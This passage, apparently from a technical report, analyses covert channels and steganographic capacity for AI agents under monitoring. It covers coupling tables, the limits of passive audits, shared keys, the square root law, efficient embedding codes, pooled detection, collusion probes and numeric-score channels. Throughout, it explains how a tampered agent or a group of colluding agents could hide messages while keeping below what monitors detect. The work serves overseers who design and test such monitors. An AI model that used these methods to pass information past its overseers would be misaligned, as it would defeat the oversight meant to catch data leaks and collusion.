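When the secret is "no", the sender always writes "Regards". When it is "yes", the sender writes "Thanks" two-thirds of the time and "Regards" otherwise. The secret has an entropy of 1 bit, the message 0.918 bits, and the two together 1.459 bits, so the mutual information is 1 + 0.918 − 1.459 = 0.459 bits.

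No other table with the same totals has lower entropy. Once the totals are fixed, the probability x of "no" together with "Thanks" determines the other three cells, and it can range from 0 to 1/3. The table's entropy is a concave function of x, so it is lowest at one end of that range. The table above has x = 0, and setting x = 1/3 gives the same table with "yes" and "no" swapped, so the two have equal entropy. *Minimum Entropy Coupling with Bottleneck* (2024) gives the general version, in which the minimum always lies at a corner of the set of allowed tables.

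A receiver who sees "Thanks" knows the answer is "yes". One who sees "Regards" should guess "no" and will be right three times in four. Overall, the receiver guesses correctly five times in six, compared with half the time without the message. Half of the message's entropy carries no information about the answer, because when the answer is "yes" the sender has to choose the sign-off partly at random to keep both sign-offs at their normal frequencies.

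A full bit would get through if the honest messages could be split into two groups, each with a total probability of exactly one half. This is possible for the summaries with frequencies 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, but not for the two sign-offs. With many messages, even deciding whether such a split exists is a hard computing problem. Kovačević, Stanojević and Šenk (2013), in *On the Entropy of Couplings*, introduced the minimum-entropy coupling and showed that finding one is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

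Good approximations are available, however. *Minimum-Entropy Couplings and their Applications* (2019) gives an efficient algorithm that comes within 1 bit of the lowest entropy. *Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier* (Compton and Katz, 2023) proves that a simple greedy algorithm comes within about 0.53 bits for two distributions. An overseer can therefore build a greedy table, calculate its mutual information and add 0.53 bits to get a guaranteed upper limit on the leak. This is useless for a channel as small as the sign-off, because the margin is larger than the leak. The message's entropy is a better limit there. The method is also impractical for free text, because the table would have to include every possible page.

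### Why two messages can carry more than twice as much

The two-round figures quoted earlier from Pandey and colleagues come from this example. When each sign-off has a new secret, a sender that knows both secrets in advance can pass 1.394 bits, about three times as much as with one.

Looking at the pair as a single message explains the gain. There are four equally likely pairs of secrets. An honest sender produces the four pairs of sign-offs with probabilities 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9. The following table reaches the maximum, with R for "Regards", T for "Thanks" and the probabilities in thirty-sixths:

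| Secrets | R, R | R, T | T, R | T, T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, no | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| No, yes | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Yes, no | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Yes, yes | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 16 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 36 |

The smaller pieces of probability fit together better, so the sender wastes less of its messages' entropy on random choices. It wasted 0.459 bits in the one-round table and wastes 0.443 bits over both rounds here, about half as much per message. The secrets no longer match the sign-offs one by one, so a monitor who tried to decode each message separately would miss much of what the two messages reveal together.

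A sender that must send its first sign-off before it learns the second secret can't use this table, but it can still pass 1.099 bits over the two rounds. It treats the first round like a single message. If it wrote "Thanks", the receiver knows the first secret, and the second round adds another 0.459 bits. If it wrote "Regards", the receiver is still unsure of the first secret, so the sender can use its second sign-off to reduce that doubt while also saying something about the second secret. The second round then adds 0.730 bits. "Regards" comes first two-thirds of the time, so the second round adds 0.640 bits on average.

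An overseer who wants an upper limit on the hidden information in a long exchange should therefore analyse the whole transcript or use the entropies of the individual messages, which can be safely added when honest messages are independent. For two sign-offs, the entropy limit is 1.837 bits.

### The limit for long sequences

As the number of sign-offs grows, the waste per message shrinks towards zero, and the hidden rate of a sender that knows all its secrets in advance approaches the full 0.918 bits. Wang and Moulin show the general result for covers made of independent symbols that all follow the same distribution. If the sender can write anything and the monitor only reads, the capacity under perfect undetectability is the entropy of one cover symbol.

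They also consider a sender who starts from a text somebody else wrote and may alter it only slightly. If S is the original symbol and X the one sent, the capacity is the largest value of H(X|S) among alterations that stay within the allowed distortion and leave the overall distribution unchanged. H(X|S) measures how uncertain X remains to someone who knows S, but the receiver doesn't need to know S to decode the hidden message.

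For a cover of fair coin flips, a sender that may change up to 11% of the digits can hide half a bit per digit, and one that may change half of them can hide a full bit. Requiring perfect undetectability doesn't reduce this capacity, because the best way of hiding data leaves the digits looking like fair coin flips. It can reduce the capacity when the cover is less uniform. A model asked to correct the spelling in a document is closer to the sender limited to 11%, while a model that writes its own summary is closer to the one that may change half the digits.

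*Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* (2026) trained a language model towards the theoretical maximum. The model hid random data at about 1.8 bits per token, or some 90 bits in a 50-token summary, and a classifier could only weakly distinguish its text from normal output.

All these limits assume that the sender must pass every possible test. In *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, Harmsen and Pearlman (2008) instead define capacity for a channel combined with a particular detector. One of their illustrative detectors flags a string of binary digits if more than half of them are ones. Of the 16 four-digit strings, 11 pass, so a sender could hide 3.46 bits in each string. If honest senders write a one only 10% of the time, a sender who imitated them perfectly could hide at most 1.88 bits. At least half of all strings pass the detector at any length, so it never reduces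 capacity by more than one bit. "Undetectable" capacities for the same channel can thus differ widely, and a figure means little without a description of the monitor.

### What a passive audit can establish

Suppose an overseer has collected enough messages to know their distribution exactly, and it matches the honest one. In October 2026, Pandey and colleagues worked out what the overseer can conclude about leakage from this match. They assumed the monitor knew a great deal, including how common each private state is, how an honest sender behaves, how the receiver reacts and which attacks to suspect. It lacked only a trusted record of which private state lay behind each message.

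In a single round, the leakage can be anything from zero to the mutual information of the minimum-entropy coupling, which is 0.459 bits for the sign-off. This is because every sender with the right message frequencies corresponds to a table with the right totals, and vice versa. The table in which the message is independent of the secret gives zero, and the table for the minimum-entropy coupling gives the maximum. A sender that secretly tosses a coin each time to choose between these two tables leaks 0.093 bits, and other mixtures give every other value in the range.

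Honest messages may already reveal something about the private state, so the honest sender's leakage also falls somewhere in this interval. A different sender with the same message frequencies could leak either more or less than the honest one.

Watching the receiver's actions does not narrow the interval, because the receiver acts only on the message. If two senders produce the same messages equally often, the same actions follow equally often. For example, the monitor could see that an insurer rejects 5% of applicants under both senders without knowing whether the rejected applicants are the sick ones.

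The one-guess measure of leakage also has such an interval. For the sign-off, the chance of a correct guess can be anything from one half to five-sixths, so the min-entropy leakage can be as high as 0.737 bits. Pandey and colleagues prove that the same kind of interval exists for every gain function that gives the attacker a positive expected gain before they see the message.

A monitor who knows only the overall message frequencies can determine the leakage only if the private state or the message has just one possible value, which isn't true of any channel worth monitoring.

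A stronger monitor can check that messages are distributed correctly for each task. In the routing example with the coin-toss field, this audit puts the total leakage between 4 and 5 bits. The route accounts for 4 bits, and the audit can't determine how much of the one remaining private bit leaks. The audit determines the leakage exactly if and only if every task that can occur fixes either the rest of the private state or the honest message. If honest senders always set the extra field to 0, the route fixes the message and the leakage is exactly 4 bits. Forcing messages into a standard form for each task is meant to achieve this. With free text, the range can stay wide. In their routing experiment, Pandey and colleagues estimate that the audit left at least 0.86 of the one private bit undetermined.

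Repeated messages help the monitor only if the sender fails to imitate an honest transcript as a whole. Suppose an honest sender fills the extra field with a new coin toss each day, and a tampered one uses it to report which of two diagnoses a patient has. If the tampered sender reports the diagnosis every day, the field never changes and the monitor notices within a few days. If it reports the diagnosis once and behaves honestly on all other days, it can leave the distribution of the transcript unchanged. This requires that the two diagnoses be equally likely and unrelated to the tasks, and that honest messages depend on no private information except what the task requires.

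A monitor that knows the true private fact behind each message can detect tampering much more easily. In the routing example, the tampered sender's extra field always agrees with the fact, while the honest sender's agrees half the time. If either sender was equally likely at the start, the monitor can tell them apart with 75% accuracy after one message. The chance that an honest sender's field would match the fact in ten messages out of ten is only 1 in 1,024. More generally, a monitor that knows exactly how often each private state occurs with each message can calculate the mutual information between them. However, the monitor needs access to the records that the channel is supposed to protect. This may be acceptable for a monitor that runs on the user's own device, but not for an outside auditor.

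### What the sender and receiver must share

Even a monitor that knows the true private facts can miss a hidden message if the sender and receiver share a key. Suppose they have a new random key bit for each message, and the sender uses it to scramble the private fact before putting it in the extra field. The field then matches the fact half the time, as a fair coin toss would, so the two look unrelated to the monitor, but the receiver can use the key to unscramble the fact. Pandey and colleagues point out that the mutual information between state and message doesn't change in this case. Only the information that the message and key together carry about the state increases.

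Whether the sender needs a key depends on what the monitor knows about the secret. Von Ahn and Hopper state in *Public-Key Steganography* that two parties who have never shared a secret cannot hide messages from a monitor with unlimited computing power. Such a monitor can work out anything the receiver can, so it can decode the message and check whether the result is meaningful. The routing example still needs no key, because the monitor has no reason to expect "yes" over "no", and decoding an honest message would give each answer equally often. A sender without a key is therefore safe only as long as its secret looks random and nobody can check it.

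A monitor with ordinary limits on computing power loses much of this protection. Von Ahn and Hopper constructed methods that need no prior shared secret and are secure under standard cryptographic assumptions. Pandey and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, who constructed covert conversations between AI agents. An efficient monitor cannot distinguish these conversations from honest ones, even with access to both agents' private contexts.

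The amount of key needed varies widely between schemes. Wang and Moulin's general construction secretly reorders the whole sequence, which for 1,000 symbols takes about 8,500 bits of key, or 8.5 bits per symbol. They need no key when the cover consists of fair coin flips, the hidden message is uniformly random, and the monitor only reads the messages. Hopper and colleagues' scheme needs only a short, reusable key, because it protects only against monitors with limited computing power.

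The theories also differ in how much the sender must know about honest behaviour. In Cachin's model, everyone knows the exact cover distribution. Hopper and colleagues require only that the sender can draw perfect samples, and they warn that their proofs fail if it cannot. A person asked to write the same letter twice will remember the first attempt, so the two letters are not independent samples. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) assumes less for one class of covers. If each symbol depends only on the last k symbols, a sender that knows k can achieve perfect security without knowing the probabilities. Language does not fit this assumption well, because a word can depend on something said many pages earlier.

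A tampered agent that runs the same model as the honest one can sample from that model directly, but it may still not imitate the honest agent perfectly. To match how often each honest message appears in a given task, it may also need to know how honest messages vary across other people's private records, which it has never seen. If it guesses those frequencies wrong, its messages will differ slightly from honest ones, and each will give the monitor a little evidence of tampering.

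## How much can be hidden when the imitation is imperfect

A tampered sender that gets the honest frequencies slightly wrong gives the monitor a little evidence each time it alters a message. One message isn't enough to prove tampering, but the evidence builds up over a long exchange. The total amount the sender can hide at a fixed risk of detection therefore grows only with about the square root of the number of messages, a result known as the square root law.

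Suppose honest senders use a certain phrase in 30% of their messages, independently each time. In 100 messages, they use it 30 times on average, with a standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6. A tampered sender that adds 4.6 uses has a high but unremarkable count, because about one honest sender in six gets at least that far above 30 by chance. In 10,000 messages, the average is 3,000 and the standard deviation is 46, so a hundred times as many messages allow only ten times as many extra uses at the same risk of detection.

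A sender that kept adding 4.6 uses per hundred messages would have about 460 extra uses after 10,000 messages. That is ten standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance. To stay within one standard deviation, the sender would have to cut its rate to 0.46 per hundred.

Even an excess of one standard deviation carries some risk of detection. A monitor that flags any count more than half a standard deviation too high will catch about 69% of such senders and wrongly flag about 31% of honest ones. A more cautious sender can aim for a tenth of a standard deviation, but its allowance still grows with the square root.

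The square root comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the average evidence each message gives the monitor. If the sender raises the phrase's frequency by a small amount δ, this evidence is about 3.4δ² bits per message, or 3.4nδ² bits over n messages. To keep the total fixed as n grows, the sender must shrink δ in proportion to 1/√n. The number of extra uses, nδ, then grows in proportion to √n.

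### Altering someone else's text or picture

Researchers first worked out the law for senders who make small changes to an existing cover, usually a digital picture. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, gives a simple version. The cover has n independent binary digits, each equal to 1 with probability p. The sender uses about m of them for hidden data, and those digits equal 1 with a different probability q. If m grows faster than √n, a monitor who just counts the ones can detect the sender with an arbitrarily low error rate once n is large enough. If m grows more slowly than √n, every detector does little better than guessing once n is large enough. If m stays close to a fixed multiple of √n, that multiple limits how well any detector can do, and Ker treats its largest safe value as the true capacity.

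In the phrase example, suppose each altered message has a 40% chance of containing the phrase instead of 30%. Every ten altered messages then add one use on average. The sender can alter about 46 of 100 messages, but only about 460 of 10,000, before the expected number of uses rises by one standard deviation.

The simple theorem does not cover real text or pictures, because neighbouring words and pixels are not independent. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* extends it to covers in which each element depends on the one before. Ker and three colleagues tested the law on real pictures in *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008). They tried three hiding methods against four detectors, with covers and hidden messages of many sizes, and the results closely followed the law.

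The sender and receiver also need a long shared key that tells them where to look. Specifying 100 places in order among 10,000 takes about 1,300 bits, far more than the 100 bits those places can hold at one bit each. Ker reports that shorter keys can work, but that the key must grow at least in proportion to the hidden message. If it grows more slowly, an accurate detector exists even for messages that the square root law would allow, because the monitor has few patterns of changes to check.

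### Packing more bits into each change

The law limits how many changes the sender can make, but a change can carry more than one hidden bit. Fridrich, Lisonek and Soukal (2007) measure this in *On steganographic embedding efficiency* as the average number of hidden bits per change. The naive method puts one hidden bit in each binary position. Half the time the position already has the right value and needs no change, so the method carries 2 bits per change.

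A Hamming code, a standard tool for correcting errors in data, does better. It hides 3 bits in seven binary positions by changing at most one of them. To recover the hidden bits, the receiver writes the position number of each 1 in binary and combines these numbers digit by digit. A digit of the result is 1 if an odd number of them have a 1 in that place. For 1011010, the ones are in positions 1, 3, 4 and 6, which are 001, 011, 100 and 110 in binary, so the result is 000.

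To make the result 101, which is 5 in binary, the sender flips position 5, changing the string to 1011110. Every other three-digit result also takes at most one flip, because flipping position k combines the binary form of k with the current result, and the seven positions cover all seven non-zero patterns.

One time in eight the string already gives the right result, so the sender makes 7/8 of a change on average. Dividing the 3 hidden bits by 7/8 gives about 3.4 bits per change. Fridrich and colleagues show that efficiency depends on this average number of changes, not on the largest number the code ever needs. That largest number is one here, which would give only 3 bits per change.

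Longer Hamming codes carry more bits per change but need more positions. The naive method is the shortest code in the family:

| Positions | Hidden bits | Average share of positions changed | Bits per change | Limit for that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 in 8 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| 127 | 7 | 1 in 128 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| 1,023 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 10.0 | 11.4 |

The limit in the last column comes from counting. Let h(a) be the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. A sender who changes at most a fraction a of n binary positions, where a is no more than one half, can turn a given text into at most 2^(n·h(a)) different texts. Each hidden message needs its own text, so the sender can hide at most n·h(a) bits, or h(a)/a bits per change. With seven positions and at most one change, the sender can produce eight texts and so hide at most 3 bits. Codes that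 work on much longer blocks can approach 4.3 bits per change while still changing one position in eight on average.

A monitor that counts suspicious changes will therefore underestimate the hidden information. Suppose a sender takes 10,000 honest messages and adds or removes the phrase in 100 of them, chosen without regard to whether they contain it. About 30 of those messages lose the phrase and 70 gain it, a net increase of 40 uses, which is less than one standard deviation. Even a monitor that found all 100 changes would estimate only 200 bits at the naive rate of 2 bits each, while the changes could carry up to 808 bits.

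With only 100 messages, the sender could make ten such changes, for a net increase of four uses, and the changes could carry up to 47 bits. Multiplying the number of messages by 100 multiplies the changes by 10 but the bits by 17. Each change can carry more bits in a longer sequence because there are more places where it could occur. This is why, under the law for altered covers, the length of a hidden message can grow in proportion to √n log n, slightly faster than √n.

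### Hiding a signal in noise

The extra log n factor disappears when the receiver cannot read the altered message exactly. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) compares the law for altered covers with a similar one that Bash, Goeckel and Towsley proved for radio. In the radio version, an honest sender is silent, and the monitor hears only background noise. Over n moments, the total energy of that noise varies randomly by an amount proportional to √n, so a covert sender's total energy must stay below about that amount. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) expresses the same limit as a power per moment that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

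The receiver also gets a noisy signal and can reliably recover only about √n bits. Bash and colleagues attribute the log n factor for altered covers to the assumption of a noiseless channel. A receiver that reads every choice exactly can also extract information from the positions of the changes. Noise obscures those positions, so each unit of signal energy conveys a roughly fixed number of bits.

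If the monitor receives no noise, it detects any departure from silence, so the sender can hide nothing. The equivalent case for text is the routing message whose extra field is always 0.

The radio scheme also uses a shared key, whose length grows in proportion to √n log n and eventually exceeds that of the hidden message. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (Che, Bakshi and Jaggi, 2013) shows that the sender and receiver need no key if the monitor's channel is noisier than the receiver's. They can still send on the order of √n bits, even if the monitor knows their code.

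### Who escapes the law

In *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia*, El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2021) summarise the law with the example that a cover four times as large can hide twice as many bits at the same risk. The law does not apply to a sender that knows the cover distribution exactly, so their claim that it is valid for any way of hiding data is too strong.

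In the phrase example, a sender that knows the honest frequency is exactly 30% can remove the phrase as often as it adds it. If it also matches the honest distribution in every other respect, it achieves the perfect imitation described earlier. The evidence then stays at zero, and the sender can hide a constant number of bits per message indefinitely.

Bash and colleagues report that a sender may be able to learn the distribution while it sends messages. The monitor gets more evidence with each message, but the sender also gets more honest examples to improve its imitation with. They cite work showing that a model estimated this way can be good enough to sustain a constant rate.

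Image researchers had good reason to treat exact knowledge as unrealistic. No one has a complete statistical description of photographs, and Ker asks how anyone could confirm that a real system was perfect. Text from a language model is different because a program generates the cover. *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025) points out that such models provide explicit probabilities for their outputs. Tampered software has the right probabilities if it runs the same model as the honest agent, with the same instructions, settings and documents. A sender that runs a different model, or has to guess the honest agent's instructions, lacks them and so falls under the law. A model that hides information through its own choice of words, without software to calculate and match its probabilities, probably falls under it too.

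Both cases appeared in the routing experiment of Pandey and colleagues. Judging 16 messages together should make a weak signal stand out four times as clearly, because the signal grows sixteenfold and the chance variation only fourfold. If scores follow a bell curve, the monitor that knew the simpler sender's method should have improved from 64.5% to about 93%. It reached 97.2%, so the evidence accumulated at least as fast as the law predicts. Evidence did not accumulate in this way against the sender that preserved the distribution of messages.

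A small enough error may not matter in practice. If a sender uses the phrase 31% of the time instead of 30%, the excess reaches one standard deviation after about 2,100 messages. At 30.1%, that takes about 210,000. For an overseer who replaces the agent after a few thousand messages, the law would provide little protection against a sender with the smaller error.

The sender can also benefit from the monitor's ignorance. In a second version of their problem, Che and colleagues assume that everyone knows only a range for the channel's noise level, and find that the hidden message can grow in proportion to n. Something similar could happen with the phrase if honest models use it anywhere from 25% to 35% of the time and the monitor does not know where in this range a particular model falls. A model whose natural rate is 30% could use the phrase 33% of the time indefinitely, adding 3 uses in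 100 messages and 300 in 10,000.

A monitor can remove this advantage if it has messages from before the tampering began. Sobers and colleagues describe earlier work in which the monitor measures the background noise during quiet periods, which restores the square root law. They then show that a jammer can defeat this method by continually changing the noise level at random, even without knowing when the sender transmits. For a language model, frequent updates and changes of task could have the same effect, because the monitor could no longer use old messages to learn what normal behaviour looks like.

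### Pooling evidence across many messages

The law depends on the monitor combining all its evidence. Suppose 16 agents each send 100 messages. If the monitor judges each agent separately and tolerates an excess of one standard deviation, each agent can add 4.6 uses of the phrase, for a total of 73. If the monitor pools all 1,600 messages, the standard deviation of the total is 18, so the agents can add only 18 uses between them. A monitor that judges each session separately also allows more hidden information than one that pools them.

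Judging each item separately also produces too many false alarms. Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* considers a criminal who hides data in some of the many pictures on a computer. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of innocent pictures would flag about 30 of the 3,000 pictures on an innocent person's disk, so investigators have to combine the results into a single verdict on the whole disk.

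The criminal's best strategy depends on how the investigators use their detector's readings. Suppose the detector gives a positive reading for half of innocent pictures, for 60% of pictures that are a tenth full of hidden data, and for every completely full picture. The criminal has 100 pictures and enough data to fill ten of them. Spreading the data evenly would produce 60 positive readings on average, while filling ten pictures would produce 55. If all 100 pictures were innocent, the average would be 50. Ker finds that the criminal should always concentrate the data in as few pictures as possible if the investigators simply count positive readings.

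Investigators could instead average the readings. If hidden data raises a picture's reading in proportion to its amount, the average is the same however the data is spread across the pictures. But extreme readings can distort an average, and Ker found that some image detectors make large errors so often that the standard deviation of their errors may be infinite. In that case the average becomes reliable more slowly as the number of pictures grows, so the amount of data that can be hidden safely can grow faster than the square root of that number. With one such type of error, Ker's formula allows about 22 times as much data in a hundred times as many pictures, instead of 10 times.

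Ker also tested pooled detection in tens of millions of simulated attacks and found that it could be very reliable even when the hidden data filled a tiny fraction of the available space. Neither side has a rule that is best against every opponent. In 2010, Ker described the contest as a game with no "pure" solution, meaning that each side may have to choose its strategy partly at random. Only a few special cases had been solved by then.

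More recent simulations show that the amount of data a sender can safely hide can grow much faster than the square root of the number of pictures when the sender knows which detector the monitor uses. In *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025) simulated senders who used a detector to decide how much data to put in each picture. They varied the number of pictures, n, from 16 to 4,096 and kept the monitor's average error rate at 20%. When the sender and monitor used the same detector, and the sender spread the data to limit its effect on the detector's reading of each picture, the safe total grew roughly as n^0.8 to n^0.85. At those rates, a hundred times as many pictures can hold 40 to 50 times as much data.

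Dworetzky and Fridrich explain that the detector barely reacts to hidden data in some pictures. A larger collection contains more of these pictures, and the sender can fill them with almost no added risk of detection. Their result is compatible with the law because it measures what particular detectors miss, not what the best possible detector would. El-Arsh and colleagues likewise calculate that the limit against an ideal detector is far below the amount that practical methods appear to hide safely.

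The hidden total usually grew more slowly when the monitor and the sender used different detectors. In the most extreme case, the sender used a weak detector to pick the safest pictures to fill, the monitor used a better one, and the total grew only as n^0.13. A different detector can slow the growth even if it is no better than the sender's, which gives an overseer a reason to keep the choice of detector secret.

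### Pooling evidence across many agents

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, from August 2026, sets out a plan for pooling evidence when the agents belong to different organisations. The monitor cannot see inside the agents' models. It sees only some of their messages, tool calls and timing, from which it calculates five kinds of signal:

- statistical dependence between agents' outputs and outcomes across repeated runs
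- whether swapping the agents' identities would change the pattern
- departures from normal wording
- timing and rates of activity
- patterns in the use of tools

A classifier combines the signals into one score, and the monitor uses honest runs to set its alarm threshold so that false alarms occur at most 1% or 0.1% of the time.

The design covers groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents in simulated bidding, grant review and code review. None, a quarter or half of the agents collude, and the colluders need to pass about one to three bits per round. The monitor sees 100%, 50% or 25% of the activity. The colluders adjust their behaviour to the detector over up to eight rounds. The study labels all the figures in its results as placeholders for experiments still to come, so it provides no evidence yet about how well the detector works.

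Its theoretical limits do not depend on those experiments. By Pinsker's inequality, colluders can keep the gap between the monitor's true and false alarm rates to at most 5 percentage points if they hold the divergence to about 0.007 bits over everything the monitor judges together. In the phrase example, this allows a shift of about a tenth of a standard deviation, or 4.6 extra uses in 10,000 messages instead of 46. If the monitor sees only a random quarter of the messages, the limit on the gap halves, so the colluders can hide about twice as much at the same risk.

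The study also predicts a "frontier", a rate of hidden communication in bits per round below which no outside monitor can do better than chance. For colluders who imitate honest agents imperfectly, the square root law implies that this frontier falls as the monitor collects more rounds, roughly halving each time the number of rounds quadruples. Only perfect imitation gives colluders a rate that is safe however long the monitor watches. The study claims that giving agents more tools lowers the frontier. Under the study's own definition, extra ways to hide information should raise the frontier, because colluders could then communicate faster without detection.

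Pooling is harder when only some of the agents collude. If four of the 16 agents each add 4.6 uses of the phrase, the extra 18 uses equal one standard deviation of the whole group's total. They equal two standard deviations of the four colluders' total, but the monitor does not know which four to examine. There are 1,820 possible groups of four and 65,519 groups of two or more, and a monitor that checks them all will find some that look suspicious by chance.

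Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, point out that no known test is best for every group size and signal strength. They used probes to score each agent's internal activity and compared several ways of combining the scores, none of which was best on every task. They trained the probes on committee discussions and tested them on blackjack games in which colluding agents signalled to each other in public. For each of four open models, the best method ranked colluding games above honest ones at least 99% of the time. Language models that read the transcripts could not tell colluding games from honest ones without examples of the signalling.

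Mohsin and Rahman (2026) argue in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that such results overstate what the probes detect. In earlier tests, every colluding agent had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction alone. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction but refused it. The probe of Rose and colleagues ranked colluders above these agents only 46% of the time, which is no better than chance. A probe trained to tell the two groups apart did so perfectly, but its score fell to 61% when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing.

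A probe could partly detect the agents' decisions to collude. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions, let each choose whether to collude, and trained the probe on the choices. With the instruction removed, the probe ranked colluders above refusers 73% of the time. With a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, it caught 45% of attempts before the group voted. The best monitor reading the agents' public positions caught only 5%, partly because in 57% of attempts no colluder publicly argued for the group's goal.

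In a separate test, the researchers trained the goal of colluding into the agents' weights, so no instruction mentioned it. Probes ranked these agents above honest ones 99.5% of the time, although the result could partly reflect other traces of that training. These probes need access to each agent's internal activity, which a monitor overseeing agents from several organisations is unlikely to have.

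## How much a few numbers can carry

An overseer might let only a few probe scores leave a system, because they are easier to check than a page of text. The scores' precision or the noise in them limits how much information they can carry.

### Precision and noise

A set of m numbers stored in b bits each has 2^(mb) possible combinations, so it can carry at most mb bits. Eight 16-bit scores could hold 128 bits, the length of an encryption key. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this limit for numbers in a range of width W whose distinguishable values lie at least δ apart. Each number then has at most 1 + W/δ such values. A score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 has 101 values, which gives the 6.66 bits calculated earlier.

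Without a limit on precision, a single number could carry any amount of information. For example, a sender could encode a whole medical record in the digits after the decimal point. Allowing only a few numbers therefore doesn't limit how much information can pass unless the overseer also limits how precisely the receiver can read them.

Noise limits how much a number can carry by making nearby values hard to tell apart. Shannon showed that a number with independent, bell-curve noise added to it has a capacity of ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits, where S is the signal's power (the variance of what the sender puts in) and N is the variance of the noise. For m numbers with the same ratio and independent noise, the capacity is (m/2) log₂(1 + S/N) bits. At S/N = 100, one number carries up to about 3.3 bits and eight carry up to about 26.6.

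The formula follows from the definition of mutual information. The information a score carries about the signal equals the uncertainty about the score minus the uncertainty left once the signal is known, which comes only from the noise. Among all distributions with the same variance, the bell curve has the highest entropy, so the sender does best if the score, signal plus noise, follows one. The score's variance is S + N, so its standard deviation is √(1 + S/N) times that of the noise, and the mutual information is then the base-2 logarithm of this factor. When S/N is 100, the factor is about 10, so the score carries about as much information as a choice among ten clearly separate values.

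Each extra bit per score takes about four times the signal power, so the sender gains much more by using more scores. If eight scores share the power that one score had, each has a signal-to-noise ratio of 12.5, but together they carry 15 bits, compared with 3.3 for the single score.

An overseer can easily overestimate the noise. A probe applied twice to the same text gives practically the same score, so a receiver that has the text can calculate and subtract whatever the text contributes. Only variation that the receiver cannot predict counts as noise. The distribution of the noise matters too. If the noise always adds or subtracts exactly 1, and the sender uses only values between 0 and 1, the formula gives about 0.06 bits. But the receiver can tell from the sign of the result which way the noise went and undo it, so precision is the only remaining limit on how much the number can carry.

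### Recovering many features from a few sums

Eight scores can reveal more than eight things. Compressed sensing, a field of mathematics that took shape in the mid-2000s, shows how to recover a long list of numbers from far fewer measurements if most of those numbers are zero.

Suppose a sender tracks 10,000 features of a document, such as whether it mentions a particular city, and only five are present. The full description is a sparse vector with 10,000 entries, five of them nonzero. The sender transmits only a few weighted sums of the entries.

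If only one entry in a list is non-zero, two exact sums are enough to recover its value and position. The first adds up all the entries, and the second multiplies each entry by its position before adding. If entry 7,312 has the value 0.5, the sums are 0.5 and 3,656, and dividing 3,656 by 0.5 gives the position. But if noise changes the first sum to 0.51, the division points to entry 7,169, which may have nothing to do with the right one. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, likewise notes that any format that stores positions directly can be very compact, but a slight error can produce an unrelated result.

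Random weights tolerate noise better. Each feature gets its own list of random weights, one for each sum, called its direction. To form the message, the sender multiplies each active feature's direction by the feature's value and adds the results. A small error in one sum then slightly changes the receiver's estimates of many features rather than replacing one feature with another.

The receiver now has more unknowns than equations, so many vectors fit the sums. It looks for the one with the fewest non-zero entries. In an example with three features, the first sum is feature 1 plus feature 3, and the second is feature 2 plus feature 3. If both sums are 2, features 1 and 2 could each be 2, feature 3 could be 2 on its own, or all three could be active with values of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3. If the receiver knows that only one feature is active, the active feature must be feature 3.

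With many features, checking every possible set takes far too long. People usually choose the vector whose absolute values have the smallest total instead. This problem is convex, meaning that a solution is the best overall if no small change improves it, so computers can solve it quickly. In the small example, the three candidates have totals of 4, 2 and 2⅔, so the method correctly picks feature 3 alone. Minimising the total of the squares would instead give the vector with all three features active. In this example, the method is right whenever only one feature is active, but if the true values of features 1 and 2 were both 2, it would wrongly report feature 3.

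### Why directions need to be nearly orthogonal

Recovery works when the directions are different enough. Two directions are orthogonal, or at right angles, if multiplying their weights pair by pair and adding the products gives zero. A reading along one then picks up nothing from the other. With 100 sums, at most 100 directions can all be orthogonal to each other, but far more can be nearly orthogonal. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the possible number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which here is the number of sums.

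The Welch bound, a classical result, implies that some pair among 10,000 directions in 100 dimensions must overlap by at least 0.0995, where identical directions overlap by 1. Random directions typically overlap by about 0.1, but the worst of the 50 million pairs will overlap by about 0.5.

Small overlaps between pairs of directions don't guarantee recovery, because several features can be active at once. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, each at 120 degrees to the others. A receiver can recover any single active feature exactly if its value is positive. But if all three features have the same value, they cancel and the sums are zero, just as if no feature were active.

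A stronger condition, restricted isometry, rules this out by requiring the weighted sums to roughly preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse vector. Two different sparse vectors then can't produce the same sums. With random weights, the condition holds with high probability once the number of sums is of order k log(n/k), where n is the number of features and k is the number active. The convex method then exactly recovers every vector with at most k active features from noiseless sums.

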